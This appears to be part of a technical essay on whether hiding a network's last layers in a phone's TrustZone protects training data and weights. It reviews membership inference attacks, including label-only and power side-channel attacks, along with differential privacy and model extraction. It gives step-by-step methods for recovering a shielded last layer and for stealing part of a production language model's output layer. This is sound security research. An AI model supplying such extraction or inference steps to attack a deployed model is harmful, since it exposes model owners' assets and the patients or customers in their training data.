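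White-box access therefore still helps the attacker, by a few points in realistic tests. In both white-box attacks, the advantage comes from gradients. This gives a developer a reason to shield the last layer even if it stores very little. Without its weights, an attacker cannot turn the features into a loss or compute exact gradients for the earlier layers. If the developer shielded an early layer and left the end of the network exposed, the attacker could still read the confidence scores. The reason for shielding the last layer holds only while the attacker has no good substitute for it.

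### Where the memory sits

An activation depends on every layer before it, so the last layer's output can reveal membership even if the record is memorized in earlier weights. Researchers have changed or retrained individual layers to find the weights responsible.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a network's answer on a training record depends on having seen that record. Their memorization score is the probability that the network classifies the record correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the probability after training on the same data without it. If these probabilities were 90% and 20% for an unusual photograph, it would score 0.7. About 32% of the ImageNet images they studied scored at least 0.3.

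Estimating these scores meant training thousands of networks on random subsets, so Feldman and Zhang tried a shortcut on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on all the records, kept its features fixed and retrained only the last layer on each subset. The shortcut failed completely to find the memorized records. Leaving a record out of the last layer's training made little difference, because the features already reflected it. They took this as evidence that most memorization happens in the layers before the last one.

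*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) tested the then-common view that later layers memorize. Baldock and colleagues (2021) had reached that conclusion after finding that the wrong labels given to some training images could be read off only in the final layers. A network can learn such labels only by memorizing them.

Maini and colleagues gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels and trained several image classifiers on them. In one test, they rewound a single layer to its weights from an earlier stage of training. Rewinding the final layers hardly reduced accuracy on the mislabelled images, even when the old weights dated from before the network had learned those labels. The layers that did matter varied with the network and the data.

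In another test, they completely reset one layer of a smaller network and retrained it on only correctly labelled images, with all the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly 100% of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, because the other layers retained the memorised information.

Maini and colleagues also looked at single neurons instead of layers, and found that about five were often enough to hold a memorized image. These neurons were scattered across the network, which is a problem for a design that can hide only one block of layers. But they also found a way to train a network to memorize in neurons chosen beforehand. Switching those neurons off cut accuracy on the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99% to 3%. A developer might be able to shield such neurons, though that would require dividing the network differently between the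 two worlds.

Mislabelled images are an extreme case. A network may classify an ordinary patient's photograph correctly whether or not it trained on it, and still be slightly more confident if it did. These experiments don't measure that difference in confidence, but they show that memorization can be easiest to detect in the last layer even when it is stored in other layers.

### Language models

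*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) notes that researchers also disagree about which layers memorize in language models, perhaps because they define memorization differently. For facts, different groups have pointed to the lower, middle and final layers.

Two studies from 2026 tested for membership directly. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) used attention, the mechanism by which each layer of a language model weighs the words of a text against one another. It trained a classifier to tell members from non-members by their attention patterns and by how those patterns shifted after small changes to the text. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, each layer on its own carried a usable signal, groups of layers gave better results, and all 24 together gave the best. This supports the claim that layers complement one another more clearly than the AlexNet figures did,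 but it does not show that the last layers reveal more than the others.

A classifier of this kind can also pick up differences in topic or date between the two sets of texts. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a simple linear classifier on each layer's activations and guarded against such differences by comparing the results with those of a predictor that used only the text. In Qwen2-7B, which has 28 layers, the classifier's AUC for texts from the model's original training peaked at 0.78 around layer 20, well above the text-only predictor's.

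In a second model, Tulu3, they looked for texts from a later stage of training and found a much weaker signal. On one set of conversations, the AUC reached 0.57 in the middle layers and 0.605 at the second-to-last layer, then fell at the final one. Shielding only the final layer of either model would have left the strongest signal exposed.

Dai and colleagues also examined an attack that trains a model further to bring out signs of membership. They copied activations between the original and the retrained model, one layer at a time, to see where the difference between members and non-members arose. It arose between layers 8 and 20 on one set of mathematics problems, but on another they could determine only that it arose after layer 8.

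Attacks based on the loss can fail to detect membership. When Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on the full solutions to some mathematics problems, such an attack reached an AUC of 0.908 after two passes. When they instead rewarded the model for correct final answers, the attack's AUC stayed at 0.494, no better than guessing. Yet the model solved 17.0% of the problems it had trained on and 8.8% of the others, a gap that had barely existed before training. Hiding the loss would not have hidden this gap, because it was visible in the model's answers.

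### Taking layers away from the attacker

Ait Messaoud and colleagues came closest to testing whether hiding a layer removes the membership signal. They used GradSec, their system for shielding non-adjacent layers, to hide LeNet's second layer, but only against the attack that reconstructs images. Against membership inference, they recommend shielding the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

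Hiding the gradients of LeNet's last layer reduced the membership attack's AUC only from 0.95 to 0.85, and hiding more of the final layers reduced it little further. Hiding layers worked better for an AlexNet with three fully connected layers, where hiding all three reduced the AUC from 0.79 to 0.59.

Ait Messaoud and colleagues simulated the shield by deleting the shielded layers' gradients from the attacker's data and leaving the other layers' gradients unchanged. This simulation suits training on the device, but during ordinary inference the attacker would have to work from the exposed activations and whatever the trusted application returns.

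## Does hiding the last layers stop membership inference?

According to the third premise, an attacker who cannot see the last layers or the full output can do no better than guess. Mo and colleagues tested this with Nasr and colleagues' white-box attack. They attacked three kinds of image classifier, AlexNet, VGG-7 and ResNet-110, on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They downloaded the CIFAR-100 networks from a public collection and trained the Tiny ImageNet ones themselves.

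For CIFAR-100, the attack network was trained on 25,000 members and 5,000 non-members, then tested on 5,000 new records of each kind. The main measure was precision, the share of records labelled as members by the attack that really are members. Half the test records were members, so random guessing gives a precision of 50%.

Two series of tests hid layers from the attacker in opposite orders. One series started with the first layer and added later layers one at a time. The attacker could still use the activations and gradients of the remaining layers, as well as the network's output. The other started with the last layer and worked backwards, which also hid the output and the loss. The attacker then had only the exposed layers' activations during ordinary inference, plus their gradients during fine-tuning on the device.

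Hiding only the last layer reduced the attack's precision to about 50%, while hiding the first layers hardly changed it. Mo and colleagues report very similar results for inference and fine-tuning.

| Network and data | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images | Attack precision, nothing shielded | Attack precision, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 97.0% | 43.9% | 84.7% | 51.1% |
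| VGG-7, CIFAR-100 | 83.8% | 62.7% | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 99.6% | 72.4% | 88.3% | 50.6% |
| AlexNet, Tiny ImageNet | 40.3% | 31.5% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
| VGG-7, Tiny ImageNet | 57.1% | 48.6% | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-110, Tiny ImageNet | 62.1% | 54.2% | 54.6% | 50.2% |

In a separate test on the three CIFAR-100 networks, Mo and colleagues exposed everything except the output and varied how much of the output TrustZone returned. The attack's precision fell to about 50% whether TrustZone returned the top class, the top five classes or all 100.

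The attack's 50% accuracy is hard to explain if TrustZone returned all the confidence scores, since Nasr and colleagues reached 74.2% on a similar AlexNet from the scores alone. The paper describes the output inconsistently, so TrustZone may have returned only the class ranks, which would hide the loss. But the top-ranked class is still the predicted class, and an attacker can learn more about membership from it than the 50% suggests.

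### What the predicted class gives away

The CIFAR-100 results are a better test of the shield than the Tiny ImageNet results. On Tiny ImageNet, the attack's precision was only 54 to 57% without the shield, so there was little for the shield to remove. These networks had hardly overfitted. Their accuracy was 8 to 9 points higher on training images than on test images, compared with 53 points for AlexNet on CIFAR-100. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the success of LiRA, the black-box attack that uses reference networks, also closely follows overfitting, measured as the ratio of the loss on test records to the loss on training records.

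The accuracy gap is enough for an attack on its own. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, call it the gap attack and use it as a baseline. The attacker labels a record as a member if the network classifies it correctly, and as a non-member otherwise. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack's accuracy is

½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy) / 2

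For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, this gives an attack accuracy of ½ + (0.970 − 0.439) / 2, or 76.6%. The network correctly classifies about 4,850 of 5,000 members and about 2,195 of 5,000 non-members. The attack labels all 7,045 as members, so its precision is 4,850 / 7,045, or about 68.8%.

The same calculation gives 57.2% for VGG-7 and 57.9% for ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet it gives 56.1%, 54.0% and 53.4%, so the full white-box attack there was at most 1.2 percentage points more precise than checking whether the model's prediction was correct.

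In all six cases, the precision after shielding is lower than the gap attack's. Choquette-Choo and colleagues treat such a result as a warning sign that the defence may have disabled one attack but left the information in place. The attacker in the layer-hiding tests received no output at all, which partly excuses the result, but an app that checks moles has to show its user an answer. In the output tests, the attacker should have had at least the predicted class.

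The third premise is therefore false for these networks. Anyone who knows a record's correct class and sees AlexNet's prediction can judge whether the record was in the training data much more accurately than by guessing.

### Why did the features reveal nothing?

The layer-hiding results also conflict with the earlier work on AlexNet. Nasr and colleagues inferred membership with 74.1% accuracy from the features that enter the last layer, but Mo and colleagues left those features exposed and found almost no membership leakage.

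Different networks are an unlikely explanation, because both groups took their AlexNet from the same public collection and report almost the same accuracies for it. Supposing that Mo and colleagues hid the features along with the last layer doesn't help either, because the attacker would still have had the activation before them, which gave Nasr and colleagues 72.9%.

The attack may not have had each record's correct class as an input. Nasr and colleagues gave their attack network the class along with the activations. Mo and colleagues list activations, outputs, loss and gradients as inputs, but not the class. Once they hid the output and the loss, their attack network may have been unable to determine whether the remaining features indicated the correct class. This would explain a drop, though perhaps not all the way to 50%, because a network can also be unusually confident on its training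 records in general.

Another possible explanation is the mix of records in the attack's training data. Both groups used five members for every non-member, but Nasr and colleagues made each training batch half members and half non-members to prevent bias. Mo and colleagues do not mention doing this. Without balanced batches, an attack network with weak evidence tends to classify every record as a member. Its precision on a balanced test would then be exactly 50%, even if it gave members slightly higher scores than non-members.

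The DarkneTZ paper remarks that precision was much higher than recall, which counts against this second explanation. An attack that labels everything as a member has 100% recall (the share of members it finds), so its precision can't be higher. The paper attributes the gap to the surplus of members in the training data, although such a surplus would normally raise recall.

The fine-tuning result makes it more likely that the attack was faulty. In that experiment, the attacker also had the exposed layers' gradients, and Nasr and colleagues got 74.6% from the second-to-last layer's gradient alone. Ait Messaoud and colleagues also found that an attack on LeNet still worked well after they removed the last layer's gradients.

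*SelTZ* (2024), which proposes shielding selected weights within each layer, reuses the attack from DarkneTZ but gives it only activations. With nothing shielded, the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 91.0% for AlexNet and 94.8% for a smaller ResNet. Those activations appear to include the final output, and the tests do not cover a network with only the last layer hidden, so they do not establish whether hiding the last layers stops membership inference. Results also vary a lot between versions of the attack, since Nasr and colleagues got 74.6% from the activations of an AlexNet trained on the same dataset.

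A fairly small rerun could decide between the explanations. It would hide the last layer of the public AlexNet and train the attack on the features in all four combinations of with or without the correct class and with or without balanced batches. It would also need to measure how well the attack ranks members above non-members, which does not depend on the attacker's threshold. If accuracy returned to about 74% with the class and balanced batches, DarkneTZ's 50% would be an artifact of the attack. If it stayed near 50%, the 74.1% would be in doubt.

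### What an average precision can hide

Even a correctly measured precision of 50% would not show that everyone in the training set is safe. Suppose a test includes 5,000 members and 5,000 non-members, and an attack always recognizes 50 of the members but tosses a coin for everyone else. On average, it labels 2,525 members (50 + 2,475) and 2,500 non-members as members. Its precision is 2,525 / 5,025, or 50.2%, the same as for the shielded ResNet-110 on Tiny ImageNet.

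Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, use a similar example to argue against average measures. They recommend the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate instead. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members, and the true-positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies. To calculate the measure, a tester:

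1. Gives every record a membership score.
2. Raises the threshold until only, say, 0.1% of non-members score above it.
3. Counts the members that still do.

With 5,000 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1% allows five false alarms. The attack in the example would find its 50 members and about five more by luck, a true-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 0.1% for pure guessing. The attack is therefore eleven times better than chance by the new measure, although precision showed almost no sign of it.

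The two kinds of measure can rank attacks in opposite orders. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 92% accuracy on new images, then attacked it in several ways.

| Attack on the CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Label records with a low loss as members | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An older attack that makes confident guesses only about unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
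| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The simple loss attack was good at recognizing non-members, because an image with a very high loss was almost certainly not in the training data. But it was useless for finding members. Only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest loss were members, because easy images have a low loss whether or not the network trained on them.

LiRA avoids this problem by judging each record separately. The attacker trains many reference networks, half of them with that record, and converts each network's confidence *p* in the correct class to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A confidence of 95% becomes 2.94. Suppose, for illustration, that the networks trained with a certain photograph average 3 on this scale and the others average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. A value of 2.94 from the network under attack is then between six and seven times as likely if the photograph was in its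 training data than if it wasn't.

False alarms matter even more outside the laboratory, where members are rare. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) describes the usual test, in which half the samples are members, as unrealistic for this reason. Suppose an insurer has photographs of 10,000 customers, 100 of whom are in the hospital's training set. An attack that finds 60% of members and wrongly flags 11% of non-members has a precision of about 85% on a balanced test, like the attack on AlexNet before shielding. On the insurer's customers, it would flag 60 members and 1,089 others, so only one in 19 of the people flagged would be a member. At the rates LiRA achieved on CIFAR-10, the insurer would flag about eight members and ten others, missing most members but being right about nearly half of the people it flagged.

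Researchers have since adopted the measure widely. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) reports true-positive rates at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% and calls this best practice. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes low false-positive rates as crucial for judging privacy risk. Mo and colleagues published before this shift and reported precision and recall, each at a single threshold, so their results don't show whether a few records remain fully exposed despite the shielding.

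Two findings suggest which cases to check first. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Dynamics of Membership Privacy in Deep Learning*, tracked the risk to individual images and found that hard-to-learn ones were most exposed. In a medical dataset, these might be images of patients with unusual conditions. Carlini and colleagues also found that a small accuracy gap does not guarantee safety. At low false-positive rates, their CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack than their ImageNet network, which had a much larger gap. The low precision on Tiny ImageNet may therefore be less reassuring than it looks.

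### Attacks that need only the predicted class

The gap attack uses one predicted label per record. With more queries, an attacker can estimate the network's confidence without seeing a confidence score. Choquette-Choo and colleagues did this by altering the record until the predicted class changed. The alteration needed tends to be larger when the network trained on the record, so a large one suggests membership.

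Their most accurate single method for images searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its label. A simpler method adds random noise many times and counts how often the label stays the same. They set the threshold for membership using a network they had trained on similar data. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2021) also studied attackers who see only the label, in response to the view that hiding the scores would be an easy defence.

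| Data | Gap attack | Attack using all confidence scores | Label-only attack with many queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Hospital records | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Shopping records | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
| Location records | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |

These accuracies are high partly because Choquette-Choo and colleagues used small training sets and heavily overfitted networks. The comparison between columns matters more than the accuracies themselves. Withholding the scores lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most four points, and by almost nothing on CIFAR-100.

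They also tested MemGuard, a defence that adds misleading noise to the confidence scores but never changes the predicted class. On the hospital records, it cut the score-based attack from 84.0% to 50.0%, while the label-only attack stayed at 80.3%. Testing with only the score-based attack would have made MemGuard look perfect. DarkneTZ's tests could be misleading in the same way, because they also used an attack that relies on information the defence withholds.

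TrustZone cannot prevent a label-only attack as long as the app gives useful answers, because the attacker owns the phone and can submit as many altered photographs as they like. Searching for the smallest change that flips the label matched the score-based attack after about 2,500 queries per record. Even if each query took 0.6 seconds, the kernel time Mo and colleagues measured for a one-off inference with VGG-7, the search would take about 25 minutes per record. An attacker who controls the normal world could also skip the exposed layers and alter the features in the shared buffer directly.

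A trusted application could try to count and limit queries, but newer attacks need far fewer. *OSLO* (Peng, Roh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that used one query per record and was more precise than earlier attacks that used about 6,000. The attack altered the record in advance, using a method designed to mislead networks the attacker has no access to, and checked whether the target network still gave the right answer.

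*Enhanced Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks with Fewer Queries* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the label-only approach with LiRA's idea of judging each record separately. The attacker blends a photograph with a plain white image in equal steps and notes the step at which the target's label changes, then does the same on their own networks, which never trained on the photograph. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the label changes after 15 steps on average in those networks, with a standard deviation of 4, but after 22 in the target. The label would change sooner in about 96% of networks that had not trained on the photograph, so the photograph was probably in the target's training set.

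The attack took 5 to 30 queries per record. In some cases, it found over ten times as many members as earlier label-only attacks at a 0.1% false positive rate. In the standard setting, the attacker needs data similar to the training set, knowledge of the network's design and 20,000 queries beforehand to label that data. Shielding only part of the network makes its design easier to learn, because the attacker can read the design of every exposed layer.

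*LoMime* (2026) also reduces repeated queries, by using the network's labels to build a copy and then attacking the copy. Researchers have extended label-only attacks to language models, where the "label" is the text the model writes. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) surveys several attacks that estimate the hidden word probabilities from how similar the model's text is to the original.

Withholding the label as well would not stop an attacker who can measure the device's power use. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026) recorded the power that small processors used during inference and inferred membership from that alone, with an AUC of up to 0.907. The signal was strongest near the final decision, the computation that DarkneTZ moves into TrustZone. Moving a computation to the secure world does not stop it from drawing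 power, but they did not test TrustZone, and threat models for such designs usually exclude physical attacks.

### From white-box to black-box access

The shield could have a more modest aim, which is to leave the attacker no better off than if the network ran on the developer's server. By that standard, it only has to remove the extra advantage of having the weights. The developer has to deal with label-only attacks with or without TrustZone, because they rely on the network's answers, so it may seem unfair to blame the shield for them.

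This aim is reasonable, but Mo and colleagues went further and claimed that the attacker's success falls to random guessing. The benefit is much smaller than that. Based on figures from Nasr and colleagues, a perfect shield that still returned confidence scores would have reduced attack accuracy from about 75% to 74% on AlexNet and from 74% to 68% on DenseNet.

Shielding only the last layer may not achieve even this, because it leaves the features exposed, and a server would never send those to its users. An attacker with the features, the correct class and the predicted class knows more than a black-box attacker who sees only the label. How much more depends on how the conflict between the 74.1% and 50% figures is resolved.

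The shield does make an attack more laborious. When the whole network is exposed, an attacker can compute a record's loss in a single pass. When the last layer is hidden and the model returns only labels, the attacker has to either query it repeatedly or train an attack network on features. A casual snooper might give up, but an insurer who wants to check thousands of customers can automate the work.

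### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what a network can reveal about any one training record, including through its answers. It applies to the training procedure. Take two training sets that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible trained networks. Training is differentially private if

P(training on the first set gives a network in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(training on the second set gives a network in *S*) + δ

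A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The usual method limits the size of each record's gradient during training and adds random noise to the sum, so no single record can change the weights much.

The definition leads directly to a limit on membership inference. Let *S* contain all the networks for which an attack would label a given record as a member. If that record was in the training set, the probability of landing in *S* is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. Therefore

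true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify more than about 0.74% of members, ignoring δ. This limit also applies to attacks nobody has invented yet and to attackers who can read every weight. With ε = 8, however, the limit comes to almost 300%, so it doesn't rule out any attack.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy. Mo and colleagues cite earlier results in which a three-layer network for handwritten digits lost about 5% of its accuracy at ε = 8 and 10% at ε = 2. On CIFAR-10, the loss was around 20% with high noise. They conclude that DarkneTZ offers a better trade-off because it leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

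But because the predictions don't change, the gap attack works as well as before. AlexNet still classifies 97.0% of its training images correctly and 43.9% of the others, whether its last layer runs in the secure world or the normal world. Mo and colleagues compare a defence that reduces accuracy but protects against every attack with one that doesn't reduce accuracy but that they tested against only one attack.

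Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared several defences against label-only attacks and found that only differential privacy and a very strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced the leakage. Both lowered accuracy considerably. To match the accuracy of an undefended network, the researchers had to raise differential privacy's ε above 100, where the privacy guarantee is very weak.

Starting from a network already trained on other data gave a much better trade-off between privacy and accuracy. Differential privacy then reduced the leakage with little loss of accuracy. When only the last layer was retrained on the sensitive records, no attack did better than the gap attack, even without added noise. These experiments date from 2020 and used only 2,500 training images, so the loss of accuracy could be quite different for a larger, more recent network.

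A developer can combine differentially private training with TrustZone, since the first changes how the network trains and the second changes where its last layers run. With a small ε, though, differential privacy already limits membership inference even when the whole network is exposed. The developer would then need another reason to use TrustZone, such as stopping a rival from copying the weights.

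## What protecting the weights means, and what a hidden last layer withholds

A rival who copies a hospital's classifier can profit from it even if the weights reveal nothing about any patient. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) ranks the possible goals of copying a model by how closely the copy has to match the original.

### What a weight thief may want

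The strictest goal is an exact copy, with the same design and the same value for every weight. An attacker who sees only a network's outputs usually can't make one, because many sets of weights produce the same outputs. For example, in a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged.

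A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the original for every input, so for most thieves it is as useful as the exact weights. Even such a copy can be infeasible to extract. Jagielski and colleagues constructed networks that respond only to a tiny fraction of inputs, and an attacker might need an astronomical number of queries to find that fraction.

Fidelity and accuracy are looser goals. Fidelity is the share of realistic inputs on which the copy predicts the same class as the original, and accuracy is the share it classifies correctly. Suppose the original gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right. A copy that gets 840 of those right, plus 80 of the 100 that the original got wrong, has an accuracy of 92%, higher than the original's 90%. But its fidelity is at most 86%, because it agrees with the original on those 840 pictures and can make the same mistake on at most 20 others.

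A rival who copies a checkout classifier to sell it needs the copy to be accurate but doesn't need it to repeat the original's mistakes. Fidelity matters more to someone who copies a model to prepare another attack, a motive Jagielski and colleagues call reconnaissance. For example, an insurer who plans to run membership inference on the copy needs it to reproduce the original's confidence on each record.

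A thief with access to the device may also want the layers that compute the features, to reuse them for another task. A rival could take those layers from the checkout classifier and train a new last layer that recognises damaged packaging. The taxonomy leaves this aim out because it covers attackers who can only query a model, whereas an attacker on the device can copy every exposed layer.

### Valuable weights and private records

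Some networks are expensive to develop but contain no private data. Jagielski and colleagues mention a Google model with 340 million weights whose hardware cost $61,000 per training run, and add that finding a good design often costs more than the final training. If a company spent that much on a classifier trained only on public photographs, membership inference would do little harm, but someone who stole the weights could save a lot of money.

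The reverse can also happen. Suppose a clinic downloads a public pre-trained model and trains a new last layer on 300 photographs of its own patients, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. Hardly anyone would steal the model, since another clinic could make its own just as easily. But anyone who finds out that a certain photograph was among the 300 learns that the person in it was a patient.

Differential privacy can protect a network's training data without protecting its weights. A hospital could use it to protect the patients whose data trained an expensive melanoma classifier, but the classifier would still recognise melanoma, so a rival would still want it. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, illustrate this with a training procedure that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The procedure is differentially private,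 but an attacker can easily work out the weights from the outputs.

In the introduction to the DarkneTZ paper, Mo and colleagues promise to protect both assets under the name "model privacy". But they never tried to rebuild the hidden layer, so their results don't show how hard that would be. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) treat model stealing and membership inference as separate attacks and test defences against each.

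A stolen model can still help an attacker learn about the training data. Tramèr and colleagues copied a face-recognition model and then used the copy to reconstruct the faces of all 40 people in its training set. This took about 20 times fewer queries than attacking the original directly. *Pandora's White-Box* (2024) describes a similar two-step attack on language models, in which the attacker first steals the last layer and then uses it to compute gradients for membership inference. So even a developer who cares only about the training records has reason to ask how easily someone could recover a hidden last layer.

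### Solving for the hidden layer

ResNet18, a common image classifier, has 512 features. With 100 classes, its last layer contains

512 × 100 + 100 = 51,300 weights and biases

The last layer holds about 0.5% of the network's 11.2 million parameters. If a developer shields only this layer, the attacker can read the features *h* and whatever part of softmax(W*h* + *b*) the trusted application returns, but not W or *b*.

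Suppose first that it returns all 100 confidence scores. The logarithms of their ratios give the differences between the logits, so for any class *i*

ln(pᵢ / p₁) = (wᵢ − w₁) · h + (bᵢ − b₁)

Here wᵢ is the list of 512 weights for class *i*, and the dot means multiplying each weight difference by its feature and adding the results. The attacker knows *h* and can calculate the left side from the scores, so the only unknowns are 512 weight differences and one bias difference. The equation is linear in all of them.

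A network with only two features shows how the solution works. Take cat as class 1 and chicken as class *i*, and suppose the attacker submits three pictures (the features here are invented):

| Features | ln(chicken score / cat score) | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.2 | The bias difference is 0.2 |
| 1, 0 | 0.7 | The first weight difference is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| 1, 2 | 1.2 | The second weight difference is (1.2 − 0.2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 |

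The attacker can now calculate the ratio between the chicken and cat scores for any picture. The same three answers contain the scores for dog, so the attacker needs no more queries to compare dog with cat.

With 512 features, the attacker needs 513 independent queries, so that no query's equation follows from the others. Each answer gives one equation for each of the 99 classes other than class 1. The total is 513 × 99 = 50,787 equations, the same as the number of unknown differences.

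The other 513 numbers, which are the weights and bias of class 1, remain unknown. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights and bias would shift all the logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The attacker can therefore set class 1's weights and bias to zero and still get a layer that returns the right scores for every input. This layer is functionally equivalent to the original but not an exact copy.

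Shifting the weights of all classes by the same amount has no effect on membership inference either. The slope of the loss with respect to feature *j* is the sum of (pᵢ − yᵢ) × wᵢⱼ over all classes. The differences pᵢ − yᵢ always add up to zero, so the shift cancels out. The recovered layer therefore gives the attacker the exact loss and the exact gradients of every exposed layer, which is all the information that shielding the last layer was supposed to withhold.

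### Equation solving in practice

Tramèr and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016 to attack companies that charged for predictions. For a model with *d* inputs and two classes, they needed *d* + 1 queries, which came to 41 on average in their tests. They also trained a model for handwritten digits on Amazon's service, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds for seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every test input.

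For models with *c* classes, they used up to *c* × (*d* + 1) queries, one for each unknown number, which would be 51,300 for the ResNet18 layer. They treated the softmax equations as non-linear and solved them by gradual optimisation. Taking logarithms of ratios makes the equations linear and cuts the number of queries to 513. With either method, the number of queries depends on the size of the layer, not on how much the developer spent on training.

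The closest experiment to the ResNet18 example is in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021). They used the log-ratio method to attack text classifiers made of a public language model and a private last layer. One classifier, based on the BERT-small model, had 512 features and judged whether a sentence was positive or negative. When its owner had trained only the last layer, 513 queries were enough to build a copy that agreed with it on every test sentence. A three-class task took about twice as many queries as there were features. The extra queries help because computers round numbers, which can make the solution unstable if the attacker has only the minimum number of equations.

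The attack worked less well when the owner had also fine-tuned the earlier layers. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues could not see the real features in that case, so they approximated them with the public model's features. Agreement fell to 79% for the BERT-small classifier, even with 1,821 queries. An attacker on a phone wouldn't have this problem, because they can read the real features.

They can also replace the features in the shared buffer with numbers of their choice. If they enter all zeros, the scores reveal the differences between the biases. Setting one feature to 1 and the rest to zero then reveals the weight differences for that feature. Doing this for every feature takes 513 queries in total and requires little calculation. Even at 0.6 seconds per query, the time for a one-off inference with VGG-7, this would take about five minutes.

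### Recovering the last layer of a language model

An attacker who queries a language model on a company's server can't see its features. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, still recovered most of the information in the last layer of several OpenAI models. Their method works because a language model uses only a few thousand features to calculate logits for tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words).

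If the model has 2,048 features, every list of logits is a combination of the same 2,048 underlying lists. The attacker collects the logits for many random prompts in a table and uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to count the independent lists. The count stops growing at 2,048, which reveals the number of features. The same calculation gives the last layer's weights, but mixed together by an unknown square matrix G:

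recovered weights = W × G

The attacker can't determine G, because a model with weights W × G and suitably altered features would give exactly the same answers. Recovering the weights up to G cost less than $20 in total for two older models, ada and babbage. Carlini and colleagues estimated that doing the same for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $2,000, but they recovered only its number of features. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently used the same property to estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo has about 4,096 features.

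This attack would not work on the ResNet18 example, which has far fewer classes (100) than features (512). It is relevant because the attacker recovered the layer, except for G, with less information than an attacker facing DarkneTZ has. An attacker who can read the features does not face this ambiguity and can use the simpler equations for any number of classes.

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to a second layer, because non-linear functions separate the layers. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that much of the information about earlier layers never reaches the outputs. In a small artificial model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output.

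This makes an exact copy harder, but a thief who only wants the same outputs can ignore weights that don't affect them. Shielding two or more layers gives better protection because there is a non-linear function between them. Tramèr and colleagues found that a softmax layer with 530 unknown numbers took 530 queries to copy perfectly. A network with one more layer, of 20 neurons, had 2,225 unknown numbers, and its copy was still slightly short of perfect after 11,125 queries. The second layer raised the number of queries per unknown from one to at least five, a modest gain for such a small network. Jagielski and colleagues later recovered the weights of two-layer networks directly, but they needed very precise outputs.

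### Returning less than the full scores

The trusted application can make the equations harder to obtain by returning less of its output. If it returns only the top five classes with their scores, each query gives four ratios instead of 99. The attacker would then need at least 12,700 queries for the ResNet18 layer and would have to vary the features so that every class appears in the top five often enough.

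Rounding the scores gives limited protection. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but the copies were still much better than those made from labels alone. The tested models had at most ten classes, though. With 100 classes, many scores would round to zero at two decimal places, and an attacker can't take the logarithm of zero.

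Adding random noise to the trusted application's answers makes the recovered weights less precise. In Khilar's artificial model, the error grew in proportion to the noise. But if the application adds fresh noise to each answer, an attacker can repeat the same query and average out the noise.

Returning only the predicted class is a much stronger restriction. The attacker learns which logit was the largest but not by how much, so each query gives 99 inequalities and no equations. The attacker also can't learn the scale of the weights, because doubling every weight and bias in the last layer would make the confidence scores more extreme but leave every label unchanged. So an attacker who sees only labels can't obtain a functionally equivalent copy, which would need the right scores as well as the right labels.

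The attacker can still train a replacement layer:

1. Run pictures through the exposed layers and save the features.
2. Save the label that the trusted application returns for each picture.
3. Train a new last layer to predict those labels from the features, using the usual loss.

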